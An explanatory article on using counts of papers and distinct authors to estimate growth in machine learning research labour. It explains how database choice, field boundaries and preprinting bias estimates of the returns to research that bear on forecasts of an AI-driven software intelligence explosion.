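# Counting papers and authors to measure machine learning research labour

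## What a count of papers or authors is meant to measure

Machine learning research labour is the working time people spend finding new methods for machine learning, such as model architectures, training procedures and ways of preparing data. No statistical agency publishes a figure for it, so analysts use proxies, usually the number of papers that appear in a year and the number of distinct people named on them. Both have grown fast for more than a decade, but it is harder to know how much of that growth reflects more research work and how much reflects changes in how researchers publish.

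The demand for such a series comes mostly from people who want to know whether AI progress could speed itself up. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI, write in a note (METR, 2026) that they want to forecast whether the rapid growth in capabilities of the past five years will accelerate. AI systems already do part of the research that produces their successors. If they did all of it, every improvement would enlarge the research workforce, so the next one would come sooner. But improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

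Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares the two forces with a toy model. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling requires only three papers, it takes 1.5 months, and progress speeds up. Progress holds steady if the number of papers required exactly doubles each time.

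Nobody can yet observe that loop running without any people. But analysts can look back at the years when people did the research and compare how fast the research effort grew with how fast the software improved.

### The law of motion and the returns to research effort

Economists write this trade-off as an equation. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

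(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)I^λ

A is software efficiency, which rises as an algorithm needs less computing power to reach a fixed level of performance. The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of A. I is research input, meaning everything that goes into producing new methods. The exponent λ sets how much extra input raises the growth rate at a given moment. Doubling the input doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by less if λ is lower, because some of the added researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A divides the growth rate from a given input by 2^β. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of gains that researchers can make only once: removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of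 training data. The constant θ makes the units match.

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research effort, the number of doublings of efficiency that one doubling of input yields in the long run. It has a simple form when A and I both grow at steady rates, g_A and g_I. The left-hand side of the equation is then constant, so A^(−β)I^λ must be constant as well. Its logarithm, λ ln I − β ln A, does not change over time, which means that λg_I = βg_A. Dividing through gives

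r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

or output growth divided by input growth.

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, research input is proportional to efficiency, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate then rises with A only if λ exceeds β, that is, if r is above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, with 90 per cent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Those estimates come from Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, who measured labour by the number of distinct publishing authors. They consider the data behind the whole debate shakier than most people realise.

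Under the ratio rule, input growth is in the denominator of r, so an analyst who overestimates input growth underestimates r by the same factor. An input growth rate a fifth higher would lower an estimate of 1.2 to 1.0, the threshold between accelerating and steady progress.

The ratio is only a rough tool. For the chess engine Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues divide 55 per cent annual growth in efficiency by 23 per cent growth in the number of tests its developers ran, and get 2.4. When they fit the full equation to the detailed history, they get about 0.83. For the productivity of the US economy, the two methods nearly agree: the ratio gives 0.27 (1.41/5.15) and the fit gives 0.25. Better statistical methods still depend on the input series. When both series grow exponentially, as they roughly do in the US data, the fit can estimate r but not λ and β separately, and its estimate of r is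 again the ratio of the two growth rates.

Labour is also only one part of the input. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the Erdil work by the institute that produced it, warns that the simple model leaves this out. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates come from years in which computing power also grew quickly. Dividing by labour growth alone therefore credits researchers with gains that partly came from computing power. Even with perfect labour data, the resulting r would be too high for a world in which computing power stays fixed.

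### Why no direct figure exists

Occupational statistics are too coarse to count machine learning researchers. The international classification of occupations puts researchers of every discipline into a major group called "professionals", and a census may record a person who does machine learning research as a software developer, a university teacher or a student. In other fields, economists have estimated research labour from spending. Bloom and colleagues did this for the US economy by dividing research spending by an estimate of researchers' wages, as Erdil and colleagues describe. But this method needs spending figures that match the technology. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light among their cases but gave up because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it, and they did not know how to assemble a research series that covered all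 of these technologies.

Much of the relevant spending and staffing in machine learning is private. Chan and colleagues expect much of the data on a possible feedback loop to exist only within the companies that are automating their research. They write that estimating r properly would require knowing how each company divides its research budget among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI systems that do research.

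The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international handbook for research statistics, uses two measures to account for people who do research part of the time. A headcount is the number of individuals who contribute to research. The full-time equivalent, or FTE, is the hours a person actually spends on research in a year divided by the hours conventionally worked in a year, so two people at half time make one FTE. Nobody can count for more than one. The manual asks for both measures because leaving out everyone whose main job is something else would understate the research effort, while counting everyone who spends any time on research would overstate it. It recommends checking whether contributions below 0.1 FTE, about 20 working days, are significant enough to include. It counts doctoral students engaged in research as researchers, and it classifies people by the tasks they perform rather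 than by job title, which matters in machine learning because people employed as engineers do much of the research.

Papers, authors, people employed and full-time equivalents are therefore four different quantities, and any of them can move without the others:

- A company that hires a hundred full-time researchers and forbids them to publish adds a hundred to the headcount and a hundred FTE, but no authors and no papers.
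- A master's student who spends one month of the year on a workshop paper adds one author and about 0.08 FTE, which is under the OECD's floor.
- A team that reports one study as two papers adds a paper and nothing else.

The full-time equivalent is the closest measure of I in the law of motion, since I stands for work done, but it gives an hour of a beginner's time the same weight as an hour of a leading researcher's. A count of publishing authors is a kind of headcount taken over a whole year, with no minimum contribution, and it leaves out people whose work was not published. Writing papers is only one of nine typical research tasks on the OECD's list.

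### From papers back to labour

The link between papers and labour fits in one line:

papers = labour × share of labour aimed at publication × papers per unit of that labour

or P = L × s × k, with labour L in full-time equivalents. The equation is true by definition, because k is whatever number makes it true. Its use is that anyone who reads labour growth off a paper count has to say what s and k were doing meanwhile. The matching identity for authors is N = L × s × m, where N is the number of publishing authors and m is the number of them per FTE of publication-directed labour. With many part-time contributors, m can easily exceed one.

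*Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the identity that the number of papers equals the number of authors multiplied by output per author. This holds exactly only if the credit for each paper adds up to one. Fractional counting meets this condition by dividing the credit equally among the authors. First-author counting meets it by giving all the credit to the person listed first, so the identity must then use the number of first authors. Whole counting credits every coauthor with a full paper, so a paper with five authors is counted five times and the identity no longer holds.

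Growth rates in per cent are awkward to combine when quantities multiply. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so that

growth of papers = growth of L + growth of s + growth of k

with every term in log points. A log point is a hundredth of a unit of natural logarithm. To convert annual growth of x per cent, take 100 × ln(1 + x/100). To go back from g log points, take 100 × (e^(g/100) − 1). The doubling time in years is 69.3 divided by g. At low rates log points and per cent nearly coincide, and at the rates common in machine learning they do not.

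| Growth per year | Log points per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6.8 | 10.2 years |
| 20% | 18.2 | 3.8 years |
| 28% | 24.7 | 2.8 years |
| 50% | 40.5 | 1.7 years |
| 100% | 69.3 | 1 year |
| 152% | 92.4 | 9 months |

The choice of unit affects r. For algorithms in general, Forethought divides a median efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by research growth of about 7 per cent to get an r of around 4, which it treats as very rough. In log points, the same figures give 24.7/6.8, or 3.6. Forethought had no measure of research work, so it based the 7 per cent on US programming jobs, which grew twelvefold from 1970 to 2014, and bachelor's degrees in computer science, which grew twenty-five-fold. Jobs grew by 5.6 log points a year, which gives an r of 4.4, and degrees by 7.3, which gives 3.4.

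To measure growth over a longer span, Li and colleagues take the geometric mean of the annual counts in an early period and in a late one. They then divide the difference between the logarithms of the two means by the number of years between the periods' midpoints. For 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, the midpoints are 13 years apart. Averaging keeps a single unusual year in either period from determining the result.

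An invented field starts with 1,000 FTE of labour, 60 per cent of it aimed at publication. Each publication-directed FTE yields half a paper a year, so the field produces 300 papers a year. Five years later it has 2,000 FTE, the share has fallen to 50 per cent because more people work in companies that do not publish, and each publication-directed FTE yields 0.75 papers, which makes 750 papers a year. Papers grew by 91.6 log points over the five years, the sum of 69.3 from labour, −18.2 from the share and 40.5 from papers per publication-directed FTE. That is 18.3 log points a year for papers (20.1 per cent, doubling every 3.8 years), against 13.9 for labour (14.9 per cent, doubling every 5). If software efficiency in this field grew by 16 log points a year, the true ratio of output growth to labour growth is 1.15. An analyst who used the paper count to measure labour would report 0.87 and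 conclude that progress was bound to fade.

If publishing authors per unit of publication-directed labour rise from 1.5 to 1.8 over the same period, the number of authors goes from 900 to 1,800, doubling as labour does. The author count matches labour growth here only because the rise in m happened to cancel the fall in s. A count tracks labour growth only if the product of the other terms stays constant. In practice, an analyst can seldom defend that assumption except by arguing that each term stayed constant or by estimating how far each one moved.

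The count alone can't reveal when they change, because a steady drift in k produces a curve as smooth as steady growth in labour does. Patent counts have the same weakness. Erdil and colleagues note that a change in intellectual property law can shift the number of patents with little change in the research behind them, and an analyst who used patents as the input would then find that research effort hardly mattered.

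An error in the level is much less serious, provided it is the same multiple every year. If a database always misses half of all authors, the growth rate of the series is still correct, and in the law of motion θ absorbs the missing factor while λ, β and r stay the same. But if coverage improves from half to three-quarters over five years, that adds 8.1 log points a year to the apparent growth. The level also matters when comparing the sizes of workforces. Forethought estimates that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do some form of AI software research, most of them not working on the most capable systems, and compares them with a possible automated workforce equivalent to millions of top researchers. Missing half of the people would change that comparison by a factor of two.

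## How studies have turned papers and authors into a labour series

In 2020 Tamay Besiroglu wrote a master's thesis that compared the number of people publishing on a machine learning topic with the progress they made on it. Later studies mostly follow that design. He co-wrote two of them, and Ho and Whitfill borrowed the statistical method of the second. But the studies use different databases and definitions of the field, and the most recent one counts papers, while the earlier ones count people.

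### Studies built on publication records

According to Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Besiroglu's thesis measured research effort by counting distinct authors in Web of Science and arXiv. Web of Science is a commercial index of journals, conference proceedings and books, and arXiv is a public server where researchers can post papers before a journal or conference accepts them. He made separate series for computer vision, natural language processing and machine learning on graphs, and compared them with results on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare their systems. He had 56 measures of progress for computer vision alone. The number of authors in that field rose about tenfold, but progress on the benchmarks did not speed up, so improvement per researcher fell. He found the same in the other two fields.

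A finding that large can hold even if the count is inaccurate. Clancy shows why with corn, where research effort has risen between 6-fold and 20-fold while yields have kept growing at a steady pace. If research were as productive as ever, the share of it aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83 to 95 per cent, which he finds hard to believe. By the same reasoning, the decline in computer vision productivity would disappear only if nine-tenths of the later authors' work were irrelevant to the benchmarks. Estimating r requires a more accurate count, because the estimate depends on how fast the number of authors grew, not just on whether it grew a lot.

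Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, assembled a more detailed record from all the papers posted on arXiv between 1993 and 2021 in five categories: AI, language, computer vision, and the two machine learning categories, one under computer science and one under statistics. The record contains 115,235 papers and 223,703 authors. The ratio of authors to papers, just under two, understates the average team size because a person who wrote ten papers appears in ten author lists but is counted only once in the total.

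They matched about 90 per cent of the authors to Scopus, a database of abstracts and citations owned by the publisher Elsevier. They could then track each author's number of publications, citations (excluding self-citations) and h-index from year to year. A researcher has an h-index of 10 if ten of their papers have at least ten citations each. They also recorded fractional credit for papers and citations.

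Besiroglu and colleagues used this panel to study how much AI progress depends on researchers and how much on computing power, rather than to measure how fast the workforce grew. They trained a neural network on 49,251 publications to predict a paper's citations and the standing of the journal or conference that published it, mostly from information about its authors. The network compressed that information into a single number, which they interpret as the team's human capital, meaning research labour adjusted for quality. They then compared human capital and computing power with the gains that 136 computer vision models made over earlier ones. A 1 per cent increase in human capital was associated with about 0.3 per cent faster progress, and a 1 per cent increase in computing power with about 0.15 to 0.18 per cent faster progress.

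These scores can't simply be added up into a labour series. Human capital has no natural unit, as Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge, so a team with twice another's score has not necessarily done twice the work. But an analyst could use the underlying panel to count authors for each year, with or without fractional credit.

Erdil and colleagues went back to counting distinct authors, this time in OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly publications that labels papers with subject codes. They studied four fields:

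- For computer vision, a paper had to carry the codes for both "computer vision" and "deep learning", the use of neural networks with many layers.
- For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, they used a single code.
- They also used a single code for SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true.
- Linear programming, which finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints, had its own code as well.

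For each field they had only one figure for efficiency growth, averaged over 4 to 21 years. This was too little data to fit the law of motion directly, so they used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. Their deliberately loose starting assumptions put r between 0.03 and 37.5 with 90 per cent probability. For computer vision, a single observation narrowed this range to between 0.82 and 2.42, with a median of 1.44. The simple ratio of growth rates gives 1.45.

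The two figures are close partly because of how Erdil and colleagues set up their calculation. They used the average growth of the author count to set the time scale of their starting assumptions, so that steady growth in both efficiency and authors was the typical outcome. A wrong growth rate for authors would therefore affect the Bayesian estimate as well as the simple ratio. They say their results are sensitive to the choice of input, and that they had too little data to choose between input measures statistically.

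Ho and Whitfill's study, dated 14 November 2025 on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, uses the same database and Bayesian method. It again covers computer vision and reinforcement learning, and adds language models, for which a paper had to carry the codes for both "natural language processing" and "deep learning". Ho and Whitfill describe their input as the number of published papers. They argue that this count is a proxy for the number of researchers that gives more weight to productive ones, who publish more. They say earlier work took the same approach, although Erdil and colleagues counted authors.

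They have doubts about the paper count. Many people in AI research spend their time training models, and a paper count does not represent them directly. A count of language papers also leaves out ideas borrowed from other subfields, but adding all the papers from those subfields would bring in much unrelated work. They also built a second input measure from staff numbers and computing power at OpenAI, but it ignores everyone outside the company.

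### Two rougher approaches

Conference attendance gives a quick estimate of the field's size, but only to within an order of magnitude, because the estimate depends on a guess about what share of researchers attend. An attendance of 20,000 implies a field of 200,000 people if a tenth of them attend, or 80,000 if a quarter do. Attendance is an even weaker guide to growth, since a larger hall or the option of attending online can raise it even if the amount of research stays the same.

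Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, cover a much longer period, about five decades. They count publications in the Web of Science category "artificial intelligence" and patents that match the same phrase in Espacenet, a public patent database. Both counts double about every ten years, growing 7.2 per cent (6.9 log points) a year. But Douglas and Verstyuk treat papers and patents as research output, and measure labour by the number of people in US census data who work as computer systems analysts or computer scientists.

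That occupation includes far more people than AI research does. Douglas and Verstyuk accept this because their model still works if the census figure is always the same multiple of the true one. But if AI researchers have become a larger share of computer scientists, the census series understates the growth of AI labour. They recognise this problem for computing power. Revenue at Nvidia, the main maker of the chips used for AI, rose from 3 per cent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022, which they take as a sign that AI's share of computing has grown. AI's share of computer scientists probably grew over the same years too.

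Their model also shows that a match between two growth rates can establish little. It gives computing power an exponent of 0.2 and labour an exponent of 0.8, based on the share of value added that US research firms pay to employees. If computing power doubles every two years, it contributes 0.2 × 34.7, or 6.9 log points a year, which equals the whole growth rate of papers. Any growth in labour should have made papers grow faster, unless research productivity fell. In the last decade, the number of papers has mostly been below the model's prediction.

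### The growth rates behind the published estimates

Erdil and colleagues report how quickly efficiency doubled in each field and the value of the simple ratio r, but not how fast the number of authors, their measure of input, grew. Dividing efficiency growth by r gives that growth rate.

In computer vision, efficiency doubled every 9 months (0.75 years), which is 69.3 / 0.75 = 92.4 log points a year. Dividing that by 1.45 gives 63.7 log points a year for the number of authors, which means it grows 89 per cent a year and doubles about every 13 months. The same calculation works for the other three fields.

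| Field and period | Efficiency doubles every | Efficiency growth (log points a year) | Simple ratio r | Author growth (log points a year) | Author growth (% a year) | Rise in authors over the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 92.4 | 1.45 | 63.7 | 89% | about 580-fold |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 75.6 | 1.66 | 45.6 | 58% | 6-fold |
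| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 34.7 | 4.17 | 8.3 | 9% | 6-fold |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 11.0 | 1.51 | 7.3 | 7.5% | 4-fold |

The two older fields grew at about the same rate as Douglas and Verstyuk's count of AI papers, and at close to the 7 per cent that Forethought used for research on algorithms in general. Reinforcement learning's growth rate was about eight times that of linear programming, and computer vision's was about twelve times that of linear programming. The reinforcement learning series covers only four years, however.

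Erdil and colleagues define average input growth as the difference between the logarithms of the final and initial counts, divided by the number of years, so the counts in between have no effect on it. If the true number of computer vision authors in 2012 was twice the OpenAlex count, annual growth falls from 63.7 to 56.8 log points and r rises from 1.45 to 1.63. If it was half the OpenAlex count, growth rises to 70.6 log points and r falls to 1.31.

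An error of the same size has a larger effect in a slow-growing field. Over the 20 years of the linear programming series, doubling the first count lowers annual growth by only 3.5 log points, but that is almost half of that growth, so r rises from 1.51 to 2.9. Halving the first count lowers r to 1.02. Errors that large are less likely in an established field with many authors than in a new one. Averaging several years at each end, as Li and colleagues do, reduces the effect of a single bad year, but it does not help if the database missed people throughout the early period.

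### Why a young, narrow field grows so fast

The number of authors in a narrow field equals the number in the wider field multiplied by the narrow field's share. In log points, the narrow field's growth is therefore the wider field's growth plus the share's growth. A new field starts with a tiny share, which can multiply many times in a few years.

Suppose a wider field has 10,000 authors and grows by 20 per cent a year, or 18.2 log points. A new method starts with 50 of those authors, and ten years later a quarter of the field uses it. The wider field then has about 62,000 authors, and the narrow field of those using the method has about 15,500. The narrow field has grown by 57.3 log points a year, or 77 per cent, and 39.1 of those points come from its rising share. If its share doubles to half of all authors in the next decade, the rising share adds only 6.9 points a year, so the narrow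 field's growth rate falls by more than half even though the wider field grows as fast as before.

Erdil and colleagues' computer vision series counts only papers that are also about deep learning, and it begins at an extreme point, 2012. That was the year of AlexNet, the neural network that Besiroglu and colleagues describe as the system with which deep learning first outperformed other techniques on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled images. A researcher who had worked on image recognition for a decade and switched to neural networks in 2014 would be counted as a new author. The number of computer vision authors rose about 580-fold in this series, compared with about tenfold in Besiroglu's thesis. The databases and definitions also differ, but the deep learning requirement probably accounts for much of the gap.

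Agricultural research shows the same pattern, even though there was no new technology at the start. Clancy reports that research effort on corn and soybeans rose more than 20-fold when Bloom and colleagues counted only the breeding and engineering of better crops, but about 6-fold when they also included research on pesticides and fertilisers.

The choice between the two definitions should depend on whose work made the software more efficient. Erdil and colleagues suggest that, for a chess program, an analyst could defend counting either the people who work on the leading chess engines or everyone in the world who researches game-playing programs. A narrow count is right to include someone who moves from an older method to deep learning, because that person adds to the work on deep learning. But if the efficiency gains also drew on the work of researchers outside the narrow field, their labour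 belongs in the input too. Because that labour was already large at the start, leaving it out overstates input growth and understates r.

The effect can be large. If the labour behind computer vision had grown at 20 per cent a year, like the wider field in the example, r would be 92.4/18.2, or 5.1, instead of 1.45. Ho and Whitfill expect their OpenAI-based measure to err in the same direction. They think research staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly in academia than in AI companies, so including academia would lower input growth and raise r.

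A narrow field's early growth rate is also a poor basis for a forecast. At 89 per cent a year, a field with 100 authors in 2012 would have about 58,000 in 2022 and 34 million in 2032. The simple ratio is most reliable when efficiency and input both grow steadily, but a share that is still rising towards its limit cannot keep growing at the same rate.

### Authors or papers as the unit

If output per author stays constant, with credit for each paper divided among its coauthors, papers and authors grow at the same rate and the choice of unit does not affect r. If output per author rises, papers grow faster than authors, and the analyst has to decide why. If the average author now spends more of the year on research, the extra papers reflect extra labour and the paper count is the better measure. If researchers instead finish a paper in less time, or spread the same results over more papers,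 the extra papers involve no extra labour and the author count is better.

Ho and Whitfill's reason for counting papers makes sense when comparing individuals. Someone who publishes six papers a year probably does more research than a student who publishes one, and an author count treats them as equal. But giving prolific researchers more weight affects the growth rate only if their share of authors or the rate at which they publish changes over time.

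The number of papers is also a weak guide to the quality of a researcher's work. Besiroglu and colleagues tested their human capital measure on 4,081 publications they had kept out of the training data. It explained more than 55 per cent of the variation in later citations and in the standing of the journal or conference, four to five times as much as common measures such as the authors' earlier publications. For researchers with no more than two earlier publications, most of the common measures predicted little or nothing. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that citations and prestige are imperfect signs of scientific merit, so the test shows only that a long publication list is a poor predictor of recognition. Still, it gives little reason to think that weighting people by their papers corrects for quality.

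A paper count can also give large projects far too little weight. If a hundred people spend a year on one system and describe it in one paper, they add one to the count, while two students who write two workshop papers together add two. An author count gives the large team fifty times the weight of the students, which is much closer to the difference in labour.

But an author count can mislead when author lists get longer. The blog post *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find* uses data from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, and finds that the average team in selected AI journals grew between 1983 and 2023. The increase was steeper for prominent AI papers on arXiv in the last decade or so. Some of this growth may be because projects need more people, which an author count should pick up. But if researchers have become more willing to list minor contributors, the number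 of authors rises without more work being done, while the number of papers stays the same. Papers are also easier to count, because nobody has to work out whether two similar names belong to the same person.

The case for counting papers rather than authors is strongest when the aim is to measure research input as a whole. Ho and Whitfill use the paper count to represent the combined effect of labour and computing power. More computing power lets the same people run more experiments and perhaps publish more, so a paper count might capture some of that extra input, which an author count would miss. Bloom and colleagues also counted publications as an input when they studied medical research. Clancy explains that it is particularly hard to tell how many researchers or how much money went into a single disease.

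Papers are also an output of research, and Douglas and Verstyuk treat them that way. If papers become easier to write, using them to measure labour therefore records extra research input, even if the work and computing power behind them stay the same.

Distinct authors are therefore a better starting point than papers for a labour series, though papers are useful as a check. Ideally both counts should come from the same dataset, as they could from the panel that Besiroglu and colleagues built. If they come from two databases, a difference in growth might only mean that coverage improved faster in one than in the other.

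## Choosing a record, drawing the field and matching names

An analyst who wants papers and authors from the same dataset still has to choose one, and measured growth varies widely between datasets. Over roughly the past decade, the number of AI papers grew by about 29 log points a year on arXiv and by about 8 in OpenAlex. If the arXiv rate gave an r of 1.0, the OpenAlex rate would give 3.4. Much of the difference comes from which papers each dataset includes and how papers are classified as AI.

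### What each record contains

Li and colleagues count each arXiv paper, or preprint, once, however many revised versions follow, and date it by the first version. They treat a paper as computer science if it carries at least one of arXiv's 40 computer science categories. Authors choose the categories, and many papers carry several, which is called cross-listing. arXiv's monthly tally, *Article statistics for 2025*, also includes cross-listed papers in the computer science total.

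This inclusive rule includes a biologist's paper on protein structure that is also about machine learning. But the count can rise just because cross-listing becomes more common, and adding up the categories counts the same paper several times. Li and colleagues therefore split each paper equally among its computer science categories when they compared categories. Counted this way, the eight AI categories accounted for 70.5 per cent of the growth in computer science papers between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025. These categories are artificial intelligence, language, vision, information retrieval, machine learning, multi-agent systems, neural and evolutionary computing, and robotics.

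Conference submissions are a second record. ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, handles its reviewing on a website called OpenReview. Archived copies of its records include both rejected and accepted papers, so they show how much work researchers considered finished, regardless of how much the conference had room for. The deadline falls in the year before the conference, so submissions to the 2025 conference cover work done by 2024. The main problem is that researchers can resubmit a rejected paper to ICLR the next year, and an analyst who pools submissions to several conferences may count the same paper two or three times. This double counting grows if rejections become more common.

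Accepted papers avoid most of that double counting, but organisers can accept only as many as they can host. In *Position*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) used CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their publications at leading conferences, to count about 21,400 papers at AI conferences in 2024. Most AI conferences require authors whose papers are accepted to attend in person, and attendance at NeurIPS, the largest, was starting to exceed its venues' capacity. If organisers respond by accepting a smaller share of submissions, the number of accepted papers will grow more slowly than the amount of research.

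The conference calendar can also distort a count of accepted papers. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 106,622 full-length papers from 13 conferences between 2000 and 2024. In its data, the number of general AI papers dipped in 2012 because some conferences did not take place that year. If the missing conferences normally supplied half the papers, a series that started in 2012 would overstate growth by 5.8 log points a year over the following 12 years.

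DBLP is a bibliography of computer science journals and conferences. Li and colleagues took 5.08 million formal publications from it for 2010–2025, after removing the arXiv preprints it also lists. It covers far more than the leading conferences, but it includes all of computer science, so an analyst has to pick out machine learning by choosing journals and conferences. Its recent years are incomplete because indexing takes time, so Li and colleagues ended their main DBLP comparison in 2023, while their arXiv series runs to 2025.

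OpenAlex covers every discipline. Aaron Tay, of the Singapore Management University library, describes it as considerably broader than its commercial rivals, Scopus and Web of Science. Those two are also behind paywalls, as Küll (2022) notes in *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset*, so outsiders have more trouble checking a series built on them. But OpenAlex's breadth now extends to datasets and software, which an analyst has to filter out before counting papers.

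Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses OpenAlex for its publication counts. It found about 102,000 English-language AI publications in 2013 and about 258,000 in 2024, 6.3 per cent more than in 2023. Of the 2024 publications, about 124,000 were in journals, 62,000 in conferences and 63,000 in repositories such as arXiv. Some of the repository papers will later be counted as journal or conference papers, because a paper often appears as a preprint before OpenAlex links it to a journal or conference.

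### Growth rates in each record

The table converts these counts to log points. The arXiv and DBLP rates use three-year averages at each end of the period, while the ICLR and OpenAlex rates use single years.

| Record | Field | Years | Log points a year | % a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR submissions | Machine learning, one conference | 2017 to 2025 | 39.7 | 49% | Li and colleagues |
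| arXiv | Eight AI categories | 2010–2012 to 2023–2025 | 28.8 | 33% | Li and colleagues |
| arXiv | Computer science | 2010–2012 to 2023–2025 | 19.2 | 21% | Li and colleagues |
| arXiv | Computer science | 2010–2012 to 2021–2023 | 19.4 | 21% | Li and colleagues |
| Accepted papers, leading conferences | AI | 2015 to 2024 | about 15 | about 17% | Chen and colleagues |
| OpenAlex | AI, English only | 2013 to 2024 | 8.4 | 9% | Stanford HAI |
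| DBLP | Computer science | 2010–2012 to 2021–2023 | 5.0 | 5% | Li and colleagues |

The rate for accepted papers is an inference from two findings by Chen and colleagues. Over the decade, the number of academic staff working in AI nearly doubled, and the number of papers per staff member roughly doubled. Together these imply about four times as many papers in nine years. The arXiv rate for AI is the computer science rate of 19.2 plus the 9.5 points by which the AI categories outpaced it.

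ICLR submissions rose 23.9-fold in eight years, faster than any other record. But ICLR is a single conference, and it can grow by attracting papers that would once have gone elsewhere, just as a narrow field can grow by taking a larger share of a wider one.

The DBLP figure averages two different trends. Between 2010–2012 and 2021–2023, journal papers grew by 7.6 log points a year and conference papers by only 2.8. Counting only conference papers across computer science would therefore make research look almost stagnant while deep learning was spreading. Papers at leading AI conferences grew by about 15 log points a year. The choice of field explains part of the difference, but the choice of conferences also matters, because the most prominent ones may have grown at the expense of smaller ones.

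### Why arXiv grew faster than formal publications

Between 2010 and 2023, the number of computer science papers on arXiv rose 12.3-fold while the number of formal publications in DBLP doubled, so the number of preprints per formal publication grew about sixfold. Li and colleagues attribute part of this growth to the spread of preprinting. Over the same years, the share of DBLP authors with a linked arXiv preprint rose by 25 percentage points. When researchers who already publish in journals and conferences start posting the same papers on arXiv, the arXiv count rises without any increase in research.

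How much of the gap this explains depends on how common preprinting was at the start:

- A rise from 5 to 30 per cent is sixfold and would account for nearly all of the gap.
- A rise from 10 to 35 per cent is 3.5-fold and would account for about 70 per cent of it, measured in log points.
- A rise from 20 to 45 per cent is 2.25-fold and would account for about 45 per cent.

These calculations assume that authors who use arXiv always post the same fraction of their papers. If they began by posting an occasional paper and now post nearly everything, preprinting explains more of the growth.

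AI probably makes up a larger share of computer science papers on arXiv than of computer science as a whole, which would make arXiv grow faster even if preprinting habits had never changed. About 64 per cent of the computer science preprints that Li and colleagues collected for 2010–2025 carry one of the eight AI categories, while AI made up 40.9 per cent of computer science publications in OpenAlex in 2024, though the definitions differ. arXiv also holds papers that never reach a journal or conference, and these may have become more common.

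The spread of preprinting also inflates author counts. Li and colleagues searched DBLP for authors who first appeared in arXiv's computer science categories in 2024 and had no earlier arXiv paper in any subject. Among those they could match, 43.8 per cent already had formal computer science publications. The true share lies between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on how many of the unmatched authors had also published before. In an arXiv author count, these previously published authors appear as new in 2024.

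Comparing fields within arXiv removes some of this distortion. AI papers there grew 9.5 log points a year faster than those in the rest of computer science, and the spread of preprinting doesn't affect that difference if it was equally fast in both. Adding the difference to DBLP's rate of about 5 gives roughly 14 or 15 log points a year for formal AI publications, close to the estimate for accepted papers at leading conferences. This figure is too high if AI researchers took up preprinting faster than other computer scientists, which seems likely.

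Stanford HAI's count grows more slowly still, at 8.4 log points a year. Its definition of AI includes older topics such as knowledge-based systems and evolutionary computation, so the count starts from a large base. That rate is close to the 6.9 log points a year that Douglas and Verstyuk found over five decades in Web of Science.

For measuring labour, 29 log points a year is therefore more plausible as an upper limit on the growth of AI research than as a central estimate. Formal records such as DBLP can instead understate growth if more researchers now stop at the preprint, because they omit that work. An analyst who has to use one record should prefer arXiv for recent years, where formal indexing is incomplete, and a formal record for growth since the early 2010s, when preprinting was still spreading.

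### Deciding which papers belong to the field

Any rule for drawing a field's boundary misses some relevant papers and includes some irrelevant ones. Recall is the share of relevant papers that the rule finds, and precision is the share of the papers it finds that are relevant. A loose rule has high recall and low precision, and a strict one has the reverse.

arXiv categories are the authors' own judgement of where their work belongs. They include people who apply standard machine learning methods to another subject, provided those people choose a machine learning category. The boundary also depends on which categories the analyst selects. Besiroglu and colleagues used five, including the machine learning category that arXiv files under statistics. Li and colleagues used eight, all from computer science, which brought in robotics and information retrieval but left out statistics papers without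 a computer science cross-listing.

A keyword search looks for particular words in titles and abstracts. It is easy to reproduce, but researchers change their vocabulary. A search for "artificial intelligence" misses a paper that mentions only neural networks, and it finds more papers once the phrase becomes fashionable. Stanford HAI uses a more elaborate tool, the CSO Classifier, which works from a map of 15,000 computer science topics. It first looks for exact matches with topic names, then uses numerical representations of word meaning to find related topics. It then removes outliers and adds the broader areas that contain the remaining topics. This method finds papers that a keyword search would miss, but adding the broader areas also includes papers with only a slight link to AI.

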